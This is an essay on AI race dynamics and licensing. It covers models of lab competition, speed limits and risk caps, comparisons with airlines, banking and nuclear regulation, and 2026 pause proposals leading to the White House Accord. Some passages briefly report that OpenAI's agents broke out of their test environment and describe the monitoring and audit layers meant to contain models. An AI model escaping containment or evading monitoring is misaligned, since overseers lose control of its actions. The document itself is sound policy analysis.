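Racing also stops in the model if all the labs immediately publish all their capability findings, because they then share one frontier. A lab that does more research brings every lab's arrival forward equally, so it can't improve its own chance of winning the prize. It also stops ignoring part of the danger. With three labs, one lab's research contributes a third of the progress and a third of the danger, so the lab weighs the two in the same proportion as a common rule would. The hurdle falls to *r*, and the labs choose the slow pace on their own.

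This depends on publication being immediate and complete. Under a three-month delay, each lab would have a three-month head start on its own discoveries and would regain some of its incentive to race. Labs could also hold back their best findings. Releasing a model's parameters would not be enough, because a company can do that without revealing how it trained the model. Foreign developers could also read whatever the labs published, an effect that Gan leaves out.

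### Where the comparison weakens

The result for two labs depends heavily on the assumption that the industry's total danger stays the same when a lab leaves. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. In this version, the pressure to race hardly depends on the number of labs, and beyond three, each lab's research share can fall as more are added. Total risk still rises from one lab to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

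In this version, removing one of three labs affects the other two almost as if that lab had nearly stopped work by itself. Each would have a research share of about 35 per cent, and the total risk would be about 56 per cent. That is close to the 53 per cent in the table, but it comes from having one fewer source of accidents. The two remaining labs would race nearly as hard as before and finish in about 20 months.

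It also changes whether a government should combine the two policies. If total danger depends only on speed, removing a lab doesn't reduce it further once a speed limit binds. If each lab adds its own danger, three labs under the one-year limit on delay have a 47 per cent risk, and two would have roughly 35 per cent. Real labs probably fall between these two cases.

In Gan's model, a lab that leaves takes its chips with it, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the remaining labs divide a fixed pool of chips. If one of three equal labs left and the other two split its chips, each would have 50 per cent more. If each still devoted the same share of its chips to research, it would advance about 22 per cent faster.

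The gap between racing and a common rule also shrinks if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refitted the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowered the risk to about 4 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab's hurdle was about 7 times that of the common rule instead of 33. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce a race at 50 per cent research, because impatience and the ignored danger are enough to push labs past that share without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's figure should be higher.

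Very short takeoffs cause a similar problem. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no level of contest sensitivity makes labs settle on 50 per cent research. With the sensitivity held at its original value, they race at the 95 per cent maximum. Published forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months, so a takeoff this short is plausible. A common rule still does far better in these cases, reducing the risk from 77 to 10 per cent for a nine-month takeoff.

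In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and never change it, so they can't slow down in response to a rival's restraint or threaten to speed up if the rival cheats. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety progresses at a fixed rate, and the chance of disaster rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. When that risk is low, the firms always race. When it is intermediate, they may race or may both keep to the pace of safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, an all-out race cannot last, because either firm would gain by pausing briefly.

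In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms might restrain themselves without a speed limit if they fear disaster enough, so 53 per cent looks too pessimistic for two such firms. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier to sustain, since a firm gives up less by keeping to it. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to better safety research by racing harder. Restraint is harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can hide their most capable models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. The model has exactly two firms, so it doesn't show whether three would restrain themselves.

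Finally, Gan's model accounts for foreign labs only through the 12-month limit on delay, which is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. The United States therefore could not safely choose a 69-month takeoff by itself. For a purely American licence, the more useful comparison is 47 per cent with a speed limit against 53 per cent with two labs and no limit. The speed limit still does better, but by 6 percentage points rather than 47.

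### A speed limit as a licence condition

The speed that matters in these models is how fast research moves inside the lab, so a speed limit belongs in a developer licence or a training permit rather than a release permit. The AI Futures Project proposes several rules that a government could use as conditions of either.

| Condition | Example | What inspectors would have to establish | What stays uncertain |
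|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the lab uses its chips | The risk |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the lab's researchers use | The risk |
| A cap on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The probability of catastrophe | The length of the delay |

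The minimum shares act as a speed limit, since they leave 5 per cent for capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a slightly looser version that leaves 7.7 per cent and uses up exactly a year of delay. Because the shares fix the timetable, a government knows in advance how much of its lead it will give up, but not how much safety it will gain. If safety research achieved nothing, these minimum shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. The rule about older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

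A cap on risk has the opposite weakness, because labs have to wait for safety research when it progresses more slowly than expected. Under the cap in Gan's example, they would have to wait 25 months if safety research were half as productive as he assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. In either case, a country with a one-year lead would have to drop the cap or lose its lead.

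A cap for each company also makes the total risk depend on the number of licences again. If three companies each use up a 1 per cent monthly allowance for 30 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.9 and the probability of catastrophe is 59 per cent. With two companies, the probability is 45 per cent. But the regulator could also achieve 45 per cent with three companies by lowering each company's monthly allowance to two thirds of a per cent.

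Any of these conditions would need inspectors with deep access. The AI Futures Project suggests outside auditors with the same access as employees, and it expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. It therefore proposes making labs publish whatever they do with their safety allocation, so that a lab that used the allocation to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. The labs don't yet keep the records an auditor would want. In his paper on computing power, Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool, and that its estimate of the share of research computing spent on safety, about 6 per cent, came from one week of best-effort labels.

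Since nobody knows how productive safety research will be, a licence probably shouldn't fix one speed permanently. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Their model has only one company, though. A regulator with three licence holders would have to revise the limit for all of them at the same time, or the revision would give one of them a head start.

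## Evidence from airlines, banking and nuclear power

The models above differ on whether a race becomes safer when a competitor drops out. Airlines, banking and nuclear power offer a rough check, since firms in all three have needed government permission to operate. In each industry, the number or size of firms later changed for reasons that had little to do with new safety rules, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of competition on safety.

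### Airlines

Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, an American airline needed federal permission to fly scheduled passengers between states. Congress told the regulator to act "in accordance with the public convenience and necessity" but never defined the phrase, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission points out. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which took over in 1940, also controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly each route.

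At the start, sixteen airlines, known as trunk carriers, held the main long-distance routes. By 1978, according to FindLaw, only ten remained, with 90 per cent of the market, and no new trunk carrier had formed. The missing six had merged into other trunk carriers. A Senate subcommittee counted 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974, and the board granted none. The law did not cap the number of airlines, but a vague test and a board that saw little need for more were enough to reduce the number of trunk carriers by more than a third.

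The surviving airlines still competed hard. They couldn't undercut one another's fares, so they added flights to attract business travellers, and in the early 1970s their planes flew roughly half empty. Release permits for AI might similarly shift competition to research inside the labs.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the limits on entry, prices and routes but did not change federal safety regulation, as the Transportation Research Board's *Ensuring Competitive Pricing of Commercial Aviation* notes. The FAA went on certifying aircraft, pilots and airlines, so this comes close to a test of the effect of the number of firms alone. Competition increased, from seven major carriers serving the average major hub at deregulation to ten by 1983, according to National Academies Press.

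Flying continued to get safer. *Airline Safety*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours deregulation, counts 46 fatal accidents involving American carriers in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in a decade ending in the mid-2010s. Passenger numbers more than doubled between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the risk per journey fell by more than the number of accidents did.

The continued fall in the accident rate doesn't show that competition made flying safer. The rate had been dropping since the end of the 1920s as engines, navigation and training improved, and it might have dropped faster if the CAB had kept new airlines out. But critics of deregulation had predicted that airlines would skimp on safety, and if they did, the effect was too small to stop the decline.

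Some evidence supports the mechanism the critics feared. Between the late 1950s and the mid-1980s, less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, tended to have more accidents. Whether deregulation made flying riskier in this way depends on how much it reduced profits and on whether the protected airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety.

The FAA could also deal with a careless newcomer directly. In May 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, a low-fare airline that had begun flying in 1993, crashed and killed all 110 people on board. The FAA grounded the whole airline the next month and let it resume flying that autumn with a smaller fleet. It could do this because every airline needs its permission to fly, however many airlines there are.

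### Why a protected bank might be careful

A bank's *charter value*, or franchise value, is the value of the future profits it can earn only while it keeps its licence. The argument for protecting banks from competition is that a bank with a valuable charter has more to lose by taking excessive risks.

Suppose a careful bank earns 10 a year and values a profit 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait. Its profits after this year are then worth 90 to it today. It could instead make risky loans with an 80 per cent chance of earning 24 this year. If they fail, the bank earns nothing, the deposit insurer covers the losses and the regulator closes the bank. The gamble raises this year's expected profit from 10 to 19.2, a gain of 9.2, but the one-in-five chance of losing future profits worth 90 is an expected loss of 18, so the bank stays careful.

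Now suppose new competitors reduce the bank's profit by 5 in every profitable year. The gamble raises this year's expected profit from 5 to 15.2, a gain of 10.2. The future profits at stake are worth only 45, which makes the expected loss 9. The bank gambles because the gain exceeds the expected loss.

In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) formally modeled this argument and asked whether regulators could solve the problem by making banks put up more of their own money. It helps, because the owners lose that money if the gamble fails. But the extra capital is expensive, which lowers profits and therefore charter value, so regulators have to demand an inefficiently large amount of it.

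They recommended adding a ceiling on the interest that banks may pay depositors. Without one, a bank that plans to gamble can take its rivals' customers by offering a slightly higher rate. American regulators once imposed such a ceiling, and abolishing it was one of the main changes before the savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion.

Hellmann and colleagues mention entry restrictions only as another possible tool and don't analyse them. Their own remedy restricts how every bank competes without limiting the number of banks. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on how fast labs may develop their systems, applied equally to all of them.

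Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why major problems appeared in American banking only in the early 1980s, even though deposit insurance at a fixed price had given banks a reason to gamble for about fifty years. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks had responded by holding less capital and buying riskier assets.

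In the 1988 version of the paper, Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more charter value held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. But good management can make a bank both valuable and safe, so comparing banks can't prove that protection from competition made them more cautious.

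### The case for more banks

Protected banks also charge more for loans. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that the earlier theory was fragile because it let banks compete for deposits but not for borrowers. A business paying high interest needs a bigger success to make a profit, so it takes bigger risks and is more likely to default. When banks compete for borrowers, loan rates fall, borrowers take fewer risks and banks have fewer bad loans.

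Martinez-Miera and Repullo answered in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that this leaves out the interest paid by borrowers who don't default. That interest covers losses from defaults, and lower rates reduce it. With both effects in the model, they generally found a U-shaped relationship. When a market has very few banks, adding more lowers the risk of failure at first, then raises it once competition has reduced the income from good loans too much.

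The invented figures in this table show how the U arises. The bank has no capital of its own, pays depositors 2 per cent and loses the full amount of any loan that defaults. The last column uses a standard formula in which borrowers' fortunes are partly linked, with a correlation of 0.2.

| Competition | Loan rate | Average share of loans that default | Share that would sink the bank | Chance that the bank fails |
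|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12% | 6% | 8.9% | 22% |
| Moderate | 6% | 2% | 3.8% | 15% |
| Strong | 3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 24% |

Removing a bank makes matters worse on the left of the U, where there are few banks, because of how borrowers respond to interest rates. AI developers have nothing that corresponds closely to a borrower, so the fact that there are only three or four leading labs doesn't by itself show that removing one would make matters worse.

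### What later studies of banks found

*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) tested the two theories on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets had a higher probability of failure. They also made higher profits, so they had more to lose. The charter value argument predicts that this would make them more cautious, but they took more risk.

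Concentration is a poor measure of competition, though. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, cite evidence that American banking became more concentrated after regulators removed barriers to competition. A market may have only a few big banks because competition has already driven out weaker ones.

Jiang and colleagues instead studied changes in which banks could enter a market. American states used to keep out banks from other states, and they lifted these bans at different times between 1982 and 1995. Lifting a ban affected some banks more than others in the same state. When California opened its market to banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks further north. Comparing banks within the same state and year removes the effect of anything that hit the whole state, such as a recession.

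The sample covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. When the competition a company faced rose from fairly weak (the 25th percentile) to fairly strong (the 75th), two measures of its risk rose by about 50 per cent. Profits and charter values fell, consistent with Keeley's argument. The two risk measures are based on daily share prices, which can swing widely without the bank being close to failure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on the same deregulation found that banks had fewer bad loans afterwards.

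A nineteenth-century banking rule makes it possible to test how barriers to entry affect actual defaults. Founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people took twice as much equity as in a smaller town, as Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018) explain in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. Towns just above and just below that size were otherwise much alike, so their banks can be compared. In the published version, Carlson and colleagues (2022) found that banks in markets that were easier to enter lent more, took more risk and defaulted more often. The extra lending also went with more economic activity, so keeping competitors out had an economic downside.

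Taken together, the published studies show almost no relationship, on average, between bank competition and financial stability. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found an average close to zero. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, recoded those studies and added 35 others, for a total of 1,360 estimates. Their average was −0.001, on a scale where economists often call 0.07 small.

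An average of zero could mean that competition doesn't matter, or that it makes some banks riskier and others safer, as a U-shaped relationship would. Many of the pooled studies also rely on measures such as market share, which don't show whether a new bank could enter. The two studies of entry rules should count for more in an argument about licensing, and both found that easier entry made banks take more risk. That supports the charter value argument but doesn't settle the dispute, because there are only two such studies, both of American banks, and researchers still get opposite answers from different measures of risk.

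### Nuclear operators policing one another

Nobody can build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects plants and can order them to shut down. The NRC doesn't cap the number of operators. It approved no new reactors between 1979 and 2011, but high costs and slow growth in electricity demand had already stopped utilities from ordering them.

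In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant's neighbours received very little radiation, but every other nuclear utility faced costly new requirements, delayed licences and a frightened public. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police itself.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to grade each plant, often including engineers borrowed from other companies. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer charges more for badly graded plants. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' position after the accident.

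Peer pressure did not always work quickly. INPO complained for years about Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left. The case suggests that INPO had the most influence when backed by a regulator that could close plants.

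Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The improvement didn't depend on having few firms, since several dozen utilities belonged to INPO at the start. Most had a local monopoly and regulated prices that covered their costs, so they could share an embarrassing mistake without losing customers to one another.

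Federal law also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This makes owners pay for part of the hazard externality and gives each of them a reason to care how the others run their plants.

### When reactors were sold to competing companies

From the late 1990s, many U.S. states let companies compete to sell electricity, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. These producers sold their power at market prices, with no guarantee of covering their costs. The new owners bought reactors in several states. Davis and Wolfram reported in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the three largest companies had come to control more than a third of nuclear capacity.

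In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman asked whether the new owners cut corners on safety. She compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept over the same period. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and workers' radiation doses. Although the sold reactors were producing more electricity, she found no evidence that their safety got worse, and some signs that it improved for a given amount of electricity.

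A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Under the old regulated prices, a utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, but the new owners had to pay it themselves. Faults that threaten safety also tend to stop production, so preventing them served both profit and ordinary safety.

Competition for customers and consolidation of ownership happened at the same time, so Hausman's comparison can't separate their effects. Experienced companies running many reactors might have offset some of the harm from pressure to cut costs. Her measures are also only indirect evidence of the risk of a meltdown, since no American reactor melted down in the period, and a company could have few shutdowns while neglecting a rare but disastrous fault.

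### Applying these cases to AI

| | Airlines | Banking | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a prize for arriving first? | No | No, though a gambling bank can grow quickly | No | Possibly a very large one |
| Does one firm's accident harm the others? | Slightly, if passengers become afraid to fly | Yes, if it starts a panic | Yes, through new rules, public fear and shared liability | Slightly in a small accident, completely in the worst |
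| Do regulators know what safe operation looks like? | Yes | Partly; they often miss new kinds of risk | Mostly | Not yet |
| Do foreign firms compete? | Not on domestic routes | Yes, mainly among large banks | Not in running American reactors | Yes, some months behind |

The biggest obstacle to applying this evidence to AI is the reward for reaching AGI first. An airline that opens a route a month after its rival can still make money on it for decades, and the same is true of a bank branch or a reactor. A licence to run such a business is valuable because the business will continue. If a lab expects AGI to make its present products obsolete, the profits its licence protects may look small compared with the reward for finishing first.

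In Gan's model, each lab's ordinary business works something like charter value, because only a catastrophe would destroy it. Doubling the value of that business would lower three labs' hurdle for another month of delay from 8.3 to 5.8 per cent, close to the figure for two labs. Tripling the prize instead would raise the hurdle to 12 per cent. So a profitable licence could restrain a lab, but less so as the lab came to see AGI as close and very valuable.

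Charter value also works only if careless firms lose their licences. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, the regulator examines every bank at the end of each period and closes any that can't repay its depositors. An AI regulator has no comparable test. A more valuable licence would give a lab more reason to be careful, but also more reason to hide an accident that might lead the regulator to revoke it. INPO partly avoids this problem by keeping its reports confidential, so that plants can admit mistakes to their peers.

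AI labs have some of the shared exposure that brought the nuclear utilities together, because the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the escape of OpenAI's agents, would apply to other companies too. But the labs compete for the same customers, which the utilities of 1979 mostly did not, so a lab that reports a weakness may help its rivals win business from it. A rule like the one on nuclear liability, requiring every lab to pay towards the damage caused by any of them, would give each a reason to care about the others' safety without reducing the number of labs.

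The FAA and the NRC could let the market largely decide which firms operated because they had detailed standards to hold each firm to. AI lacks such standards, which could be a reason to have fewer labs, since a regulator with a small staff can watch two companies more closely than six. Following INPO's method, the regulator could also add to its staff by borrowing engineers from other labs, though they would be inspecting a competitor's trade secrets.

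Foreign competition limited what national rules could do even in banking. By the 1980s, American banks were complaining that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because Japanese regulators let them hold less capital. The main banking countries responded in 1988 with the Basel Accord, which set a common minimum capital requirement for banks that operated internationally. Airlines on American domestic routes never needed an equivalent because federal law barred foreign competitors.

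## Why a small group can agree more easily

A small group has some advantages in keeping an agreement to slow down. Larger industries can also restrain themselves, as several dozen nuclear utilities did when they policed one another after Three Mile Island. But the utilities were not racing, and few of them lost customers by being careful. A lab that slows down risks losing the lead, so an agreement among labs is harder to keep.

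### The arithmetic of small groups

If every lab has to watch every other, *N* labs form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and suspicion within any pair could restart the race. Going from two labs to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten. A shared inspector needs only one inspection per lab, so the same change raises the number of inspections from two to five.

More labs also mean more promises that somebody could break. If each lab has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, two labs both keep it 81 per cent of the time and five all keep it 59 per cent of the time. Raising each lab's reliability from 90 to 96 per cent would help about as much as removing three of the five labs, because all five would then keep their word about 81 per cent of the time. But the labs' choices probably aren't independent. A lab that sees its rivals keeping their word has more reason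 to keep its own, which would narrow the gap between two labs and five.

Economists usually use a repeated pricing game to study the temptation to cheat on an agreement. *N* firms agree on a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, after which a price war leaves every firm with no profit. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. If the total profit in each round is 1, keeping to the agreement is worth (1/*N*)/(1 − *δ*) to each firm and cheating is worth 1, so the agreement holds if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*N*. The minimum *δ* is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

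A round is the time it takes the other firms to notice cheating. If that is a year and firms discount money by 10 per cent a year, *δ* is 0.9, which is high enough for ten firms to cooperate. Ordinary impatience therefore wouldn't stop five labs from cooperating, but the prospect of AGI ending the game might. If each round brings a 30 per cent chance that somebody reaches AGI and the game ends, *δ* is at most 0.7, and at most three firms could cooperate.

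The pricing game leaves out the danger of racing, and including it weakens the case that fewer firms can agree more easily. Suppose firms repeat the race for a prize of 100 every year, each firm that goes fast causes a loss of 20 to every firm, and any cheating sets off permanent racing. Two firms can both stay slow if *δ* is at least 0.43. The threshold is 0.44 with three firms and 0.41 with four. All-out racing is more dangerous with more firms, so each firm loses more if the agreement breaks down. If an all-out race instead causes each firm a total loss of 40, however many take part, the threshold rises to 0.57 with three firms and 0.62 with four. As in Gan's model, the result depends heavily on whether each lab adds its own danger.

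### When the most optimistic lab decides

An agreement can also fail without anybody cheating. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. One of their examples is a team of scientists who have accidentally made a virus more dangerous and must decide whether to publish. Even if they all mean well, publication depends on whichever scientist is most optimistic about it.

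Suppose releasing a certain AI model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates the value with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single lab would release the model 16 per cent of the time. With five labs, the chance that at least one releases it is 58 per cent.

| Labs | Pairs | All keep a 90% promise | *δ* needed in the pricing game | At least one releases the harmful model |
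|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 0.50 | 29% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 4 | 6 | 66% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 59% | 0.80 | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member give weight to the others' judgement, for instance by following a majority vote. If the five labs voted, a majority would wrongly favour release only 3 per cent of the time, which is less often than one lab deciding alone and much less often than two deciding separately. The vote works so well because the errors in this example are independent. Real labs read the same papers and hire one another's researchers, so they may well make the same mistake. A vote would then help less, but the extra labs would also do less harm.

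If releases required a permit, the final decision would rest with the regulator rather than the most optimistic lab, however many labs there were, though the regulator's judgement could also be wrong.

### What experiments on collusion found

Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested how the number of firms affects collusion in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004). Volunteers acted as firms, repeatedly choosing how much to produce in markets of two, three, four or five. If all the firms had produced less, the price and everybody's profit would have risen, but each firm gained by producing a little more than the others. Pairs sometimes held output down. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups produced even more than the theory predicts.

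This is the best evidence for the claim that a few firms restrain themselves more easily, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from getting down to two. But the volunteers couldn't talk to one another. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann let some of their volunteers talk, in markets where firms set prices. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and it helped medium-sized groups most. AI executives talk to one another and to the press all the time, so the experiments with talking seem closer to their situation. Neither set of experiments had stakes anything like those of an AI race.

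A regulator might watch a small group more closely. With 60 inspectors, it could assign 30 to each of two labs but only 12 to each of five. Hiring 90 more would give all five labs 30 inspectors each. At $400,000 per inspector, this would cost $36 million a year, which is small compared with a $1 billion training run, though finding 90 suitable people might be harder than paying them. With more labs, the regulator could also compare their claims. If one lab insists that a safety test takes three months and four others finish it in three weeks, inspectors can ask the first lab to explain the difference.

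### Two firms can still race

Fudenberg and Koh show that even two firms, the fewest that can race, may be too many. In their model, there is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below a *safety threshold*, which rises steadily as alignment research and institutions improve. If that firm exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Under the *racing strategy*, a firm always goes at full speed. The *pacing strategy* depends on where the firms stand:

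- If they are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.
- If they are level and slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up.
- If one is behind, it goes at full speed. The leader may wait for it, or run further ahead before waiting.
- If they are level but too far above the threshold, both race, because waiting would cost too much.

Whether firms race or keep pace with safety depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up half a year of progress every year. If both firms raced, each one's profit would grow 5 percentage points a year faster than if both kept pace (half of 20 − 10). But a firm whose rival will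 race anyway gains 10 points by racing too (half of 20).

| Yearly danger once AI is ahead of safety | What two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race |
| 5% to 10% | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can pace, and permanent racing breaks down |

Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *g* is the speed of safety as a share of the maximum. The middle region runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. Its width is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is wider when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit more. If the danger grows as AI gets further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant risk.

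In most of that middle region both firms would prefer to pace, yet they can still end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough of a loss to keep the race going.

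AI companies are growing much faster than 20 per cent a year. If both profit effects were five times as large, the boundaries would rise to 25 and 50 per cent, so two fast-growing firms could keep racing at a level of danger that would horrify everyone else. But the model assumes that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Executives who also cared about the victims, or about their own lives, would slow down sooner.

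### When a rival's best model is hidden

These results assume that each firm can see how far the other has got. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

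The firms don't sustain pacing, however short the delay, when the danger is below the lower boundary, but they can sustain it with any delay when the danger is high enough. Between these levels, they can sustain it only up to a maximum delay, which depends heavily on the danger. With the values that Fudenberg and Koh use for several of their illustrations and a constant risk above the threshold, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum delay about seven times as long.

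They suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their internal research. The evaluation group METR already does this kind of work. Closing one of three labs would leave the other two with just as much to hide.

### From a call for a pause to the White House Accord

The events of 2026 give some idea of how far real labs get towards agreement. According to Axios, no frontier lab had explicitly asked for a coordinated way to pause AI development worldwide until Anthropic did so on 4 June. This was in effect a conditional offer, since a coordinated pause requires a lab to stop only if others do. Anthropic also disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

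The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July. The employees who signed it said that the world still lacked the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The petition had 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,386 by September. Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies.

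The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than an immediate one, with a neutral party able to check that every company was obeying the same rules. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented when signing that labs should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

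By early September the language was more urgent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while investigating incidents, but both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

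Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
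3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment research. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. Within a few weeks, the leaders of four rival labs had publicly backed slower development.

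On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should

- monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into outside systems;
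- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it again; and
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the question is a fair one to ask of a voluntary scheme.

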